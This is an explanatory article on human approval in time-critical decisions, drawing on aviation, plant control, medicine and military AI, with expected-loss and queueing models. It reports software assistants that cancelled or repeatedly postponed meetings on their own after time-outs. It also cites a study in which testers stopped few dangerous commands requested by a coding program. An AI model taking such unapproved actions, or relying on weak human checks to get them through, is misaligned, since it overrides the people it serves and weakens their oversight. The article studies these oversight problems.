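# Human Approval in Urgent Decisions: Response Speed against Deliberation

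## What is a human bottleneck in an urgent decision?

A human bottleneck is a step that needs a person and limits how fast, or how often, a process can act. Designers and lawmakers add many of these steps on purpose. On some warships, a sailor must press a button before the air-defence system fires. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty US government policies that require a person to oversee algorithmic decisions or take part in them.

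For most decisions, waiting for a person's approval does little harm. An urgent decision concerns something that carries on while the person thinks, such as an approaching aircraft, so the right answer can arrive too late to be of use. Engineers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, first for remote-controlled vehicles, cockpits and industrial plants, and it has come up again with AI systems that write software or select targets. The problem is difficult because the pause for approval slows the process but may also be the only chance for anyone to catch a mistake.

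### One alarm in a cockpit

Suppose two airliners are converging. Each carries a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft independently of ground controllers. When the system calculates that the two will pass too close, it picks a manoeuvre and calls out "climb, climb, climb" to one of the crews. That crew should begin the climb within five seconds, according to *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), a handbook chapter on how people and machines divide control.

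This is one pass through a decision loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, interpreting, choosing and acting. TCAS performs the first three steps, and the pilot acts. The loop's latency is the time between a signal and the action taken on it, and the five-second rule limits the pilot's share of that time. In guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, US regulators warn that a slow response can reduce or cancel the protection.

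The pilot is ordinarily in the loop, which means that no action follows until a person approves it. Here the pilot also has to carry out the action. Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023) describes another arrangement, in which the autopilot flies the avoidance manoeuvre. The crew is then on the loop, which means that the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)*, a position paper from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, says this mode avoids overreactions and manoeuvres in the wrong direction, and that a pilot can still choose to fly the manoeuvre by hand.

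People can also govern a system in advance, or "before the loop", by deciding when, how and within what limits it may act, and reviewing it afterwards. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, after the controller and TCAS had given different orders. According to Airbus, crews at the time had no clear shared procedure for such a conflict and reacted inconsistently. The International Civil Aviation Organization and national authorities then decided that a TCAS order takes precedence over a controller's. Officials made that judgement once, on the ground, so that no crew would have to make it in five seconds after an alarm. IATA, the airlines' trade association, says pilots must respond immediately and as indicated unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

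One flight can have people in all of these places, so saying that a system has "a human in the loop" tells us little about it. Saxton (2026), in *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?*, complains that speakers use the phrase for at least four arrangements, including some in which nobody could step in before the system acts. Writers also disagree about related terms. Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, describes programmers as "on the loop" when they build and manage the process by which AI agents write code. That role is closer to governing in advance than to watching a system, ready to intervene.

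### What silence means

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) give a finer, ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and mechanical arms. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. Inagaki puts the ordinary TCAS alarm at level 4, where the computer suggests one action and leaves the rest to the person. Most of the argument over urgent decisions is about the levels just above that.

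| Level | What the computer does | If the person says nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Executes its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens | The Aegis naval defence system in "automatic special" mode: everything is automatic except the fire button |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then executes | The action goes ahead | Ground-collision avoidance in combat aircraft: the computer warns "pull up", and takes control if the pilot does not respond |
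| 7 | Executes, then informs the person | The action has already begun | Aegis in fully automated mode (level 7 or higher) |

Levels 5 and 6 can involve the same computer, warning and person, but they differ in the time-out default, which is what happens if no person answers before the deadline. If a pilot has blacked out or an operator is busy with another screen, a level 5 system treats the silence as a refusal and does not act, while a level 6 system treats it as consent and acts. The danger at level 5 is therefore a miss, a failure to act on a real threat, while at level 6 it is that the machine acts on a false alarm because nobody objected in time. At level 7 the machine acts whether or not anyone answers, and the person can only halt or undo what it has started.

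*Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred "management by consent", under which the automation may not act without explicit approval, most often because they wanted control. They leaned more towards "management by exception", under which the automation may act on its own initiative, when time pressure or workload was high or the task was less critical. These stated preferences do not show which design works better. Inagaki summarises more direct evidence from a simulation in which he and two colleagues modelled part of the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant. They compared levels 5, 6 and 7 for a task involving one valve in one pipe. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish the sequence, while level 7 put the least mental load on the operator, so the best level depended on which of these the designers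 wanted to minimise.

The scale does not specify how long the veto window lasts, and a level 6 system with a half-second window is in practice a level 7 system. Dekker and Woods point out in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* that the scale also leaves open how the person should decide when to step in. Shneiderman (2020) objects to putting automation and human control on a single scale, where more of one always means less of the other. He would measure them separately and aim for high levels of both. The Airbus mode arguably achieves this, since the autopilot flies the escape and the pilot can take back control.

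### Too late, or too many

A human step can hold up a loop in two ways, which call for different remedies. The first is latency, when a single answer comes too late. For example, if an engine fails during the take-off run, the crew should stop if the aircraft is below a certain speed, called V1. Once it has reached V1, they should continue the take-off and come back to land. Inagaki gives the pilot one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to stop and begin to close the throttles. Adding a second pilot to share the thinking would not give them more time. In Inagaki's mathematical model, the pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate.

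Throughput is the bottleneck when one person could answer each case soon enough, but there are too many cases. Air traffic control has this problem because a controller handles every aircraft in a sector individually, so the number of controllers limits the traffic. Researchers in the 1970s modelled a pilot's monitoring work as a queue with a single server. Suppose a reviewer needs 30 seconds on average for each alert and can therefore clear 120 an hour. In the simplest model, where alerts arrive at random and handling times vary at random, the average time from arrival to answer is 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the number of alerts the reviewer can clear per hour and λ is the number that arrive. At 60 alerts an hour, the average is one minute. At 108, it is five minutes, even though the reviewer works just as fast. At 120, the backlog grows without limit. A throughput problem therefore becomes a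 latency problem well before the reviewer reaches capacity, and in this case adding a second reviewer does help.

In the 1990s, air traffic control planners proposed another solution, in which aircraft would keep themselves apart and controllers would step in only in exceptional cases. Dekker and Woods tested this idea by briefing working controllers, pilots and dispatchers on the future rules and then presenting them with simulated incidents. Controllers found it hard to justify stepping in early, because little had gone wrong yet and doing so would reduce airspace capacity, but if they waited, they had to take over a situation that was already deteriorating. No such system existed, but the trade-off between gathering evidence and acting in time does not depend on the details of the plan. Moving the controller from in the loop to on the loop relieved the throughput limit, but the latency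 limit returned when quick action mattered most.

### Where the urgency comes from

Deadlines also differ in who or what sets them. Some deadlines are physical. When two aircraft are converging, their speed and distance determine how much time is available, and no decision-maker can negotiate for more. When an engine fails during takeoff, the remaining runway limits the time in the same way.

Strategic urgency comes from an opponent. The Phalanx, a shipboard gun that navies have used against incoming missiles since 1980, has an automatic mode in which it can search, track, fire and assess the result without human input. Saxton explains that this is because a sea-skimming missile leaves only two or three seconds to react. Physics also sets that time, but an opponent chose the missile and can choose a different one after seeing how quickly the defence responds.

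In other cases, somebody on the same side chose or accepted the tempo and could have declined it. Olson (2000), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes the Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew had expected to fly past the airport and land from the far side, but they accepted a clearance to go straight in, which left them with considerable work and little time. In their hurry, they entered "R" into the flight computer for a radio beacon called Rozo. The computer selected a different beacon nearly 100 miles away and turned the aircraft off course as it descended among mountains. The crew took almost a minute to notice. This fits the wider research Olson reviews, which shows that people under time pressure use less information and stick to one strategy.

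The end of that flight was urgent in the physical sense. A ground-proximity alarm sounded and the pilots began to climb at once, but they failed to retract the speed brakes they had extended for the descent. Inagaki thinks a mechanism to retract them automatically could have prevented the crash, and he may be right. But the crew could also have refused the new approach a few minutes earlier, and then nobody would have needed to react faster. An analyst who looks only at the last seconds will see a case for automation and miss the self-imposed deadline that came before.

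### What the human step supplies

The value of a delay depends on what the person does with it. Crootof and colleagues sort the roles a human can play in an algorithmic decision into nine groups, and warn that regulators often add a person without deciding which role that person should play. For urgent decisions, four human contributions matter most.

A person may correct the machine's errors. TCAS occasionally issues an unnecessary order, and Inagaki notes that pilots may disregard one when they are definitely sure it is wrong. However, it is hard to be that sure with only five seconds to respond.

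A person may have information that the machine lacks. An alarm that works correctly can still call for a manoeuvre that a damaged aircraft cannot safely fly, and IATA's exception for the safety of the aircraft allows for such knowledge. Supplying this knowledge differs from correcting an error, because a better sensor or a program with fewer faults will not remove the need for it unless somebody has built in the missing fact.

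Human approval can also settle who had the right to decide and who must answer for the result, even when it does not improve the decision. For example, guidance that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes treats a crew that does not respond to a TCAS order as having taken on responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart. The arrangement can also go badly wrong, as in the "responsibility-authority double bind" Olson describes, where the pilot answers for the flight but cannot override the automation flying it.

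Human approval also adds delay, which Crootof and colleagues list under "friction". A required signature slows a process even if the signatory never refuses. During the pause, a faulty reading may clear, another report may come in, or someone may have second thoughts. If somebody merely chose the deadline, this time may be the most useful thing the human step provides. Those who want to speed up a loop usually count it as pure loss, which is correct when the decision concerns an approaching aircraft.

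### Two positions

One school holds that people should make the decisions before an emergency and stay out of the individual steps. This keeps human control but moves it to a time when people have hours to think, colleagues to consult and past cases to study. During an emergency, people have the least attention to spare for supervising a machine, and a crew that improvises may do the opposite of what the other crew expects. Rules set in advance apply to everyone alike, and experts can improve them with years of experience. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes a later TCAS version that has better logic for reversing an order and replaces "adjust vertical speed" with the plainer "level off". For automated processes generally, Kennesaw State University's *Is Human In The Loop AI Doomed?* argues that approving every decision will not scale, and recommends continuous monitoring of the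 whole process, with kill switches. On this view, requiring approval in a fast loop mostly adds delay and lets everyone believe in a safeguard that doesn't work because there is too little time to deliberate.

The other school wants a person who can still say no at the moment of action. People write rules for the cases they can imagine, and Olson reports that designers cannot anticipate every situation in which a pilot would have good reason to override the machine. According to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), the earlier version of TCAS would not reverse its order when two aircraft converging in altitude stayed within 100 feet of each other. This flaw contributed to the Überlingen collision and to an accident near Yaizu, Japan, the year before, although the engineers who wrote the logic had had plenty of time to think. The essay *Keep humans in the loop* proposes more broadly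 that systems have some protection against coordination failures, in which everyone acts sensibly and all end up worse off, as long as they are made up of people who deal with one another and keep some control. Without people in the individual steps, the process may run exactly as its rules prescribe, with nobody there to notice that the rules no longer fit and refuse to go along.

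## When is waiting for a person worth the delay?

Waiting for approval is worthwhile when a mistaken action would have serious consequences and damage builds up slowly in the meantime. It does harm when the damage is fast and a mistaken action would matter little. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, quantify a closely related choice, whether a person or a machine should detect failures. They calculate the expected value of each option, meaning its average result over many such cases, and give the task to whichever has the higher value. The calculation uses the probability that a failure has occurred, the rates of misses and false alarms for each, and the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions. For an urgent decision, it must also include the harm caused by the time the person takes.

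### What a delay costs

Suppose a sensor at a chemical plant reports a leak. The control system can shut down the production line at once, or it can wait for an engineer to approve the shutdown. Let p be the probability that the leak is real and F the cost of a needless shutdown. If the system acts on every alarm, its average loss per alarm is (1 − p)F. If it waits, the average loss is

pct + pmM + (1 − p)fF

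The first term is the damage a real leak does during the wait, where c is the damage per minute and t is the wait in minutes. The second term covers real leaks that the engineer dismisses. She does this at a rate m, and each dismissal adds a further M to the damage. The last term covers false alarms, which she approves at a rate f.

Suppose one alarm in five is real (p = 0.2) and a real leak does 2 units of damage a minute. The engineer takes 30 minutes to respond, then wrongly dismisses 5% of real alarms and wrongly approves a shutdown for 5% of false ones. Each leak she dismisses does a further 200 units of damage. If a needless shutdown does 10 units of damage, shutting down at once loses an average of 8 units per alarm and waiting for her loses 14.4, of which 12 comes from the delay. The two policies would break even at a wait of 14 minutes. If a needless shutdown does 50 units of damage,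 shutting down at once loses 40 and waiting loses 16. Waiting would then be better for any delay under 90 minutes.

Rearranging the terms makes it clearer what she has to achieve. Waiting is better when

pct < (1 − p)(1 − f)F − pmM

The left side is the damage from the delay. The right side is the loss she avoids by preventing needless shutdowns, minus the loss from the real leaks she dismisses. If she dismisses too many real leaks, the right side is negative, and the approval step does harm even if she answers instantly. When a needless shutdown causes a loss of 10, this happens once she dismisses more than 19% of real leaks.

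A better sensor also shortens the break-even wait. If half of the alarms are real, the wait for the expensive shutdown falls from 90 minutes to about 19, because the engineer has fewer needless shutdowns to prevent and a real leak is more likely to be running while she thinks. An approval step that made sense when the designers added it can therefore do more harm than good as the sensor improves, even though the engineer's judgment is as good as before.

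### A wait that grows with the workload

The delay depends on how many other alarms the engineer has to handle. Suppose she reviews alarms from several plants and spends five minutes on each, so she can clear 12 an hour. In the simple random queue described earlier, the average time from alarm to answer is 30 minutes if 10 alarms arrive per hour, and 60 minutes if 11 arrive. The extra alarm doubles the delay and, when a needless shutdown costs 50, increases the loss due to waiting from 16 to 28.

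For the cheap shutdown, waiting for approval is better than acting immediately only if fewer than about eight alarms arrive per hour. At that rate the approver is still idle a third of the time, so a manager who checks whether she looks overworked will not notice that her approval is no longer worth the wait. Some responses also take much longer than average. When the mean response time is 30 minutes, one alarm in 20 takes more than 90 minutes. If damage accelerates instead of building up steadily, those few cases may account for most of the loss.

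Hiring another engineer would help, but so would sending her fewer alarms. Suppose 10 alarms arrive per hour, half for lines that cost 10 to shut down needlessly and half for lines that cost 50. If the system shut down the line at every alarm without asking her, the average loss would be 24 per alarm. If she reviews every alarm, the average loss is 15.2. If the system shuts down the lower-cost lines itself and sends her only the others, the alarms where her judgement is worth most no longer wait behind the rest. She then answers in under nine minutes on average, and the average loss over all the alarms falls to 7.7.

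Another remedy is to let some cases move ahead in the queue. Inagaki describes a 1970s queueing model of a pilot's monitoring in which a large error on the flight display interrupts whatever else the pilot is watching. The urgent case gets attention sooner, but everything behind it waits longer.

### Acting first and asking afterwards

The comparison so far has covered only shutting the line down and doing nothing until the engineer answers. The system can often take a provisional action instead, a quick, reversible step that keeps the situation stable while she deliberates. For example, the plant's control system might close one valve. Security teams do something similar when they cut a suspect computer off from the network, and they can measure how long containment takes.

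Suppose that closing the valve stops the damage, and that closing it for a false alarm causes a loss of 3 if the engineer reopens it. If a needless shutdown causes a loss of 50, real leaks that she dismisses still add 2 to the average loss, and false alarms that she confirms add another 2. Needless closures that she reverses add 0.8 × 0.95 × 3, or 2.28. The total is 6.28, well below the loss from either of the other policies.

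| Policy | Average loss if a needless shutdown costs 10 | Average loss if it costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down on every alarm | 8 | 40 |
| Wait 30 minutes for approval | 14.4 | 16 |
| Close the valve, then ask | 4.68 | 6.28 |

The provisional action prevents damage during the delay and keeps the benefit of the engineer's judgement, but only if the holding step stops the damage completely. If the valve stops only half of it, both totals rise by 6, and shutting down at once is again better for the cheap line. The cost of 3 also assumes that somebody reopens the valve reasonably soon. A closure that lasts all weekend because the reviewer has a backlog may cost as much as the shutdown it was meant to avoid.

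*StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) tests AI models that make decisions as a situation changes. In one scenario, a call recorder must pause while a customer reads out card details. The application keeps using the model's last answer until a new one arrives, and the benchmark measures the share of time during which the answer in use is correct. If a model always answers correctly but takes five seconds to respond, the answer in use will be wrong for five seconds after each change. If the correct answer changes every ten seconds, the answer in use will be correct half the time.

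The model Astra, at a low reasoning setting, chose correctly in 99.9% of situations when scoring ignored time, but its correct decisions were in force only 49.5% of the time, averaged over a range of speeds. The commercial model Jev answered in 0.23 seconds and chose correctly in only 62.4% of situations, but scored 58.5% when time counted. The best system, in which Astra corrected a fast model's answers, scored 69.5%. The scenarios were synthetic and the slow corrector was a model, so the results do not measure how well a person would do in that role. The combination also outperformed each model alone only when the fast one was already fairly good. A provisional action has the same weakness, because a bad first step leaves the reviewer with more to repair.

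### When nobody can undo the action

Some actions have no reversible version. Suppose the plant can stop a leak only by dumping the whole batch of chemicals. Two economics papers from 1974, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* by Claude Henry, analysed choices of this kind. A government that preserves a natural area can still build there later, but it cannot restore the area after building. If the government expects to learn more in the meantime, comparing only the average benefits of building now and never building will undervalue preservation. Preservation has an additional benefit, called option value, because it leaves both choices open.

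In the plant example, suppose that dumping the batch needlessly loses 50. If the system had to make a final choice immediately, dumping the batch would lose 40 on average and ignoring the alarm would lose 52, so it should dump. But waiting half an hour for the engineer loses only 16, including the loss from the delay. The chance to find out whether the alarm is real is therefore worth 24 compared with dumping the batch immediately.

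Option value depends on learning something during the wait. If the engineer sees only the sensor reading that the machine has already used, and approves whatever it proposes, then waiting for her adds 12 units of damage and no information. Inaction can also be irreversible. A ship's crew cannot recall an interceptor after firing it, but they cannot undo a missile strike either. Irreversible actions therefore do not always need human approval. The case for waiting is strong when the action would remove choices that waiting would preserve, and it weakens when the threat will remove those choices anyway.

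### How much evidence is enough?

A fixed 30-minute review wastes time on alarms that become clear after five minutes. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a better rule during the Second World War and set it out in *Sequential Analysis* (1947). After each observation, the tester calculates how many times more probable the evidence so far would be if the threat were real than if it were not. If this ratio is above an upper limit, the tester concludes that the threat is real. If it is below a lower limit, the tester dismisses the threat, and if it is between the two, the tester makes another observation. The limits depend on the error rates the tester will accept.

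Suppose the engineer can make independent checks, each of which is right 75% of the time. A check that points to a leak multiplies the ratio by three, and a check that points the other way divides it by three. If she stops when one side leads by three checks, she will be wrong in 3.6% of cases and will need 5.6 checks on average. If she instead fixed the number of checks in advance and went with the majority, she would need 11 to be as accurate. The first method needs fewer on average because easy cases end early, some after three checks. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

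The standard rule needs adjusting for alarms because it assumes that every observation does the same harm, whereas delay does harm only if the threat is real. The expected harm from waiting another minute is pc, where p is now the engineer's current estimate of the probability of a leak. At 20% it is 0.4 units, and at 75% it is 1.5. She should therefore act sooner as the evidence for a leak mounts, but can keep checking an alarm that is probably false. She must also make sure that the checks are independent, because three readings from the same faulty sensor are worth little more than one.

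In *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, Horvitz and Rutledge (2013) consider actions that may do less good the later they come. Their program, Protos, advises on emergency treatment. It calculates the probability of a disease with increasing precision while the patient goes untreated. Before each step, it estimates how much that step is likely to improve the decision and subtracts the expected loss from the delay. Once the result is zero or less, it stops and recommends the best treatment given its current estimate.

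Horvitz and Rutledge measure the harm of delay by asking a decision-maker to imagine a treatment that either cures the illness immediately or kills the patient painlessly. The decision-maker then states what risk of death would make this gamble as good as receiving the ordinary treatment at a given time. The acceptable risk rises as the ordinary treatment comes later, and that increase is the harm of waiting. They express it in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death.

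In one of Horvitz and Rutledge's cases, a patient with very low blood pressure has either heart failure or too little blood. One treatment removes fluid from the body and the other adds it, and the wrong one could be fatal. With average figures for the harm from delay, Protos ran for 115 seconds, by which time further calculation could not have changed its advice to treat for heart failure. Horvitz and Rutledge then lowered the patient's blood pressure, which made the value of correct treatment decay eight times as fast. Protos gave the same advice after 30 seconds, while further calculation could still have changed it. At the faster rate of decay, about 79% of the value of treating heart failure remains after 30 seconds, but only 40% after 115.

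Delay also changes how much proof an action needs. As delay makes a dangerous treatment less useful, the doctor must be more confident of the diagnosis to justify it, so "treat" can turn into "do not treat" without any new evidence about the disease. Horvitz and Rutledge found that small changes in how harmful they assumed delay to be sometimes reversed the recommendation. Greater urgency sometimes even made the program, Protos, deliberate for longer, because the required level of proof moved in step with its estimate of how likely the disease was. Protos looked only one step ahead, and it could rate each extra step as worthwhile while the patient's prospects steadily got worse. People can make the same mistake when they repeatedly ask for ten more minutes.

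These cases were simplified, and their urgency figures came from a single emergency physician, who was also one of the authors. They illustrate the reasoning but do not show that Protos would save patients. A real doctor can also order a test, which takes time but provides new information. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) includes such decisions among the possible actions, which makes finding the best sequence a difficult planning problem.

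### Who decides near take-off speed?

The value of an action can also change abruptly. At the take-off decision speed, V1, the right response to an engine failure switches from stopping to continuing, so a decision to stop that was right just before V1 may be wrong by the time the pilot closes the throttles.

In Inagaki's model of this decision, both the machine and the pilot can be wrong. The sensor may report a failure that has not happened. The pilot may mistake a burst tyre or a bird strike for an engine failure, or hesitate because he can't tell whether the alert is true. The harm from a wrong or late decision varies with the circumstances. Inagaki calculated the expected loss for different divisions of authority between pilot and machine, given that an alert has sounded.

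That calculation supports his conclusion that authority should pass from the pilot to the computer near V1 if the pilot might hesitate. This fits the expected-loss comparison above. At low speed, the pilot still has time to use judgement and avoid a needless stop. At intermediate speeds, the better choice depends on the situation. Near V1, a moment's hesitation can send the aircraft off the end of the runway, so the computer may be safer even though its sensor is imperfect. In the model, the computer gets authority because it responds faster, not because it understands the failure better than the pilot does.

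Designers could make the pilot's decision easier instead of moving authority. A conventional display shows "Engine failure", and the pilot has to work out that this means "stop" below V1 and "go" above it. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, tested a display that shows "Go" or "Abort". It was more effective than a conventional display in their experiment. However, according to Inagaki, decisions were less accurate with the better display alone than when authority could pass between the person and the computer. This counts against the principle that a human must always have the final say, at least for this decision, but it does not show how large the benefit of sharing authority would be on real runways, where a false alert could make a computer abort a good take-off.

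Time limits also vary greatly between warnings. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, notes that a ground-proximity warning gives pilots 20 to 30 seconds before a possible impact, while a collision warning in a car may give the driver, who has less training, only a few. For cases where the machine must act immediately, he adds a "level 6.5" to Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the computer tells the person what it is about to do and then does it. The announcement makes the action less surprising, but the person can't veto it.

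### Handing a decision back and forth

Near V1 there is time for at most one transfer of authority, but slower decisions allow several. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) studied this in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* using Electric Elves, a network of software assistants that their research group used every day in the second half of 2000. Each assistant acted for one person, for example by rescheduling a meeting if its user would be late.

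In an early version, an assistant that had asked its user for a decision would wait indefinitely, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then had the assistant make the decision itself if the user did not answer within five minutes. This led to new failures. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another, applying a rule it had learned, postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

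Scerri and colleagues replaced the single time limit with what they call a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of handovers. They write the original rule as H(5)A, meaning the human has control for five minutes and then the agent decides. A longer strategy can include a step that allows more time for the decision but causes some disruption, such as telling everyone that the meeting will start 15 minutes late. To compare strategies, they take the quality of the decision each person or agent is likely to make, subtract the harm caused by waiting for it, and average over the possible response times.

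In this model, the agent should take a decision back when the expected harm from waiting longer outweighs the expected benefit of the person's judgement. If each minute of delay adds the same harm, and the person is as likely to answer in the next minute as in any other, the agent should never take back a decision it was right to hand over. The expected harm and benefit of waiting longer are the same after ten minutes of silence as they were at the start. A deadline makes sense if the harm accelerates, or if a long silence suggests that nobody is there.

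The model also explains why a uniform five-minute limit worked badly. Users took five minutes on average to answer at their desks and an hour on a handheld device. If the chance of an answer is constant over time, a five-minute limit catches 63% of answers from desks but only 8% from handhelds. When no answer arrives in time, the assistant decides, which is harmless only when its judgement is about as good as the user's. Extra time helps most when the person is moderately likely to answer, because it makes little difference if they are about to reply anyway or cannot be reached.

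Over seven months, the revised system monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of their meetings were moved or cancelled, and the assistants usually made at least half of those changes themselves. Scerri and colleagues judged the decisions sensible, but a scheduling mistake does little harm, and their system assumed that users' answers were always correct. In an emergency, it would not be safe to assume that mistakes do little harm or that people answer correctly.

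Frequent handovers also have a drawback that this model leaves out, because everyone needs to know who is in control. Inagaki describes the 1994 crash of an Airbus at Nagoya, Japan, in which the pilot unintentionally told the autopilot to abandon the landing and then tried to land anyway. The autopilot countered his inputs as a disturbance, and the two pushed harder against each other. Inagaki also cites an experiment that switched a tracking task between a person and a machine every 15, 30 or 60 seconds and found that switching too often disrupted performance.

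### Unknown odds and rare disasters

All of these calculations need the probability that an alarm is real, which is sometimes unknown. If a type of alarm has sounded only twice, the records are too sparse to give a reliable figure. A rough range may still be enough. In the plant example, when a needless shutdown costs 50, waiting 30 minutes is better than acting at once as long as fewer than 40% of alarms are real, so the engineers need to know only whether the share is above or below 40%. The provisional closure does better than either policy at any probability between about 5% and 82%, which gives people who cannot estimate the odds another reason to look for a reversible step.

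If the range spans the threshold, expected value gives no single answer. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss other decision criteria. One standard criterion is to choose the policy you would regret least in the worst case. Suppose the engineers know only that between 10% and 60% of alarms are real, and they have no reversible step. Acting at once could be up to 36 units worse than waiting, while waiting could be up to 23 units worse than acting, so by this criterion they should wait. Someone who trusted the 60% figure would reasonably disagree.

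An average cost can also hide the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 needless shutdowns cost 5 each, and the other starts a fire that costs 5,005. The average is 10, so the earlier calculation still favours acting at once over a 30-minute wait. But over 1,000 needless shutdowns, the chance of at least one fire is 63%. A large company might accept that risk, but a fire would bankrupt a small one before it could benefit from the savings on later alarms. Waiting can also risk ruin if a missed leak could destroy the plant, so the possibility of a rare disaster does not always favour human approval.

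One response is to set limits that the calculation may not override. Scerri and colleagues let users forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime, or require the assistant to ask them in certain situations. The program then looked for the best strategy within those limits. A plant could similarly require a person's approval for any shutdown that might start a fire. Its managers might also want a named person to answer for such a decision, and the formula doesn't account for that. They can still use the formula to calculate the cost of the rule, which is 6.4 units per alarm for the cheap shutdown with a 30-minute wait.

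## Do people asked to approve fast decisions really check them?

People asked to approve fast decisions often don't check them properly. In the chemical plant example, waiting up to 90 minutes for the engineer's approval was worthwhile only because she stopped 95% of needless shutdowns. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a study of 1,053 paid testers who had to approve a coding program's commands. Each session included one clearly dangerous request, and the testers stopped 13.6% of these. If the engineer stopped only 13.6% of needless shutdowns, and nothing else changed, waiting for her would be worthwhile only if it took less than nine minutes.

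Some people catch the error even when someone is pressing them to let it through. Researchers have mostly looked to the task to explain why others miss it, because even a diligent person would miss errors in many of these checks.

### The operator's impossible task

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial plants and cockpits. Designers who think human operators are unreliable automate what they can and leave the operators the rest, which often includes emergencies. Operators lose their skill when they no longer run the plant by hand, so a formerly experienced operator may be inexperienced by the time they have to take over, when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. Because the most reliable systems give operators the least practice, they may need the most spending on training.

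Operators also lose track of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in within seconds can act only on minimal information.

Checking the computer's decisions is harder still. A company installs the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whose decision to accept when the operator and computer disagree. Bainbridge calls the operator's job "an impossible task". The designers could make the computer work at a pace and by methods the operator can follow, but they would lose some of the speed they wanted.

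Some managers try to keep operators attentive by making them write a log. Bainbridge objects that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People can also click "approve" without noticing what they are approving.

### Three ways to miss an error

One cause is a loss of vigilance, as attention fades when little happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps for two hours. They had to respond whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which it did rarely and at irregular intervals. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each half-hour after that. They still caught almost three-quarters of the jumps, so Bainbridge goes too far when she cites Mackworth's work for her claim that nobody can watch such a display effectively for more than about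 half an hour. But Mackworth's observers knew exactly what to look for, unlike someone watching for an unfamiliar fault.

People can also look straight at a problem and not act. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column from the Financial Times, mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object. Victor and colleagues published what appears to be the same work in 2018. They told 76 people that a car had limits and that the driver was responsible, then had them supervise it on a test track, where it steered and braked very reliably. After about half an hour, an obstacle appeared that the car would not avoid. Twenty-one drivers hit it while looking at it, so a camera that monitors whether drivers are watching the road would not have detected a problem. The psychologist Mica Endsley defines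 situation awareness as perceiving what is around you, understanding it and predicting what it will do next. These drivers had perceived the obstacle, but many expected the car to deal with it.

The third cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) with 80 students and a simple flight simulation. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students the aid was usually right and the gauges always were. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, the students followed the aid about 65% of the time.

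Professionals also follow wrong suggestions, though students in a laboratory may be unusually trusting. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers classified 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82% and 46% correctly. Experience helped a good deal, but wrong suggestions still misled experts who could see the images themselves.

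### What people do with a backlog

Each person in these experiments had a manageable number of cases. Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, argue that this will change in three steps in war with AI-enabled weapons. First, sensors and autonomous systems create more decisions and speed them up, and people no longer control when they must decide. Next, a backlog forms, and overloaded people decide badly, late or not at all. Finally, they find ways to clear the backlog.

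They can ask for help, but in a crisis everyone else is overloaded too. Giving up goes against military culture. That leaves improvisation, of which Hill and Gerras describe three kinds:

- Bundling: an officer approves a whole group of the machine's recommendations with one decision, and knows less about each.
- Deference: the officer accepts recommendations without the scrutiny that the procedure requires.
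- Altering the settings: the officer lowers the priority of some decisions, cuts the information shown for each, or lets the machine handle more of them alone.

All three shorten the queue by handing real decisions to the machine, while the organisation still says a human is in the loop. They can also disrupt others' work, because an officer who allows himself more time for one type of decision may delay a step that another unit depends on. This is a forecast, which Hill and Gerras support with psychology and examples rather than a test of such a system.

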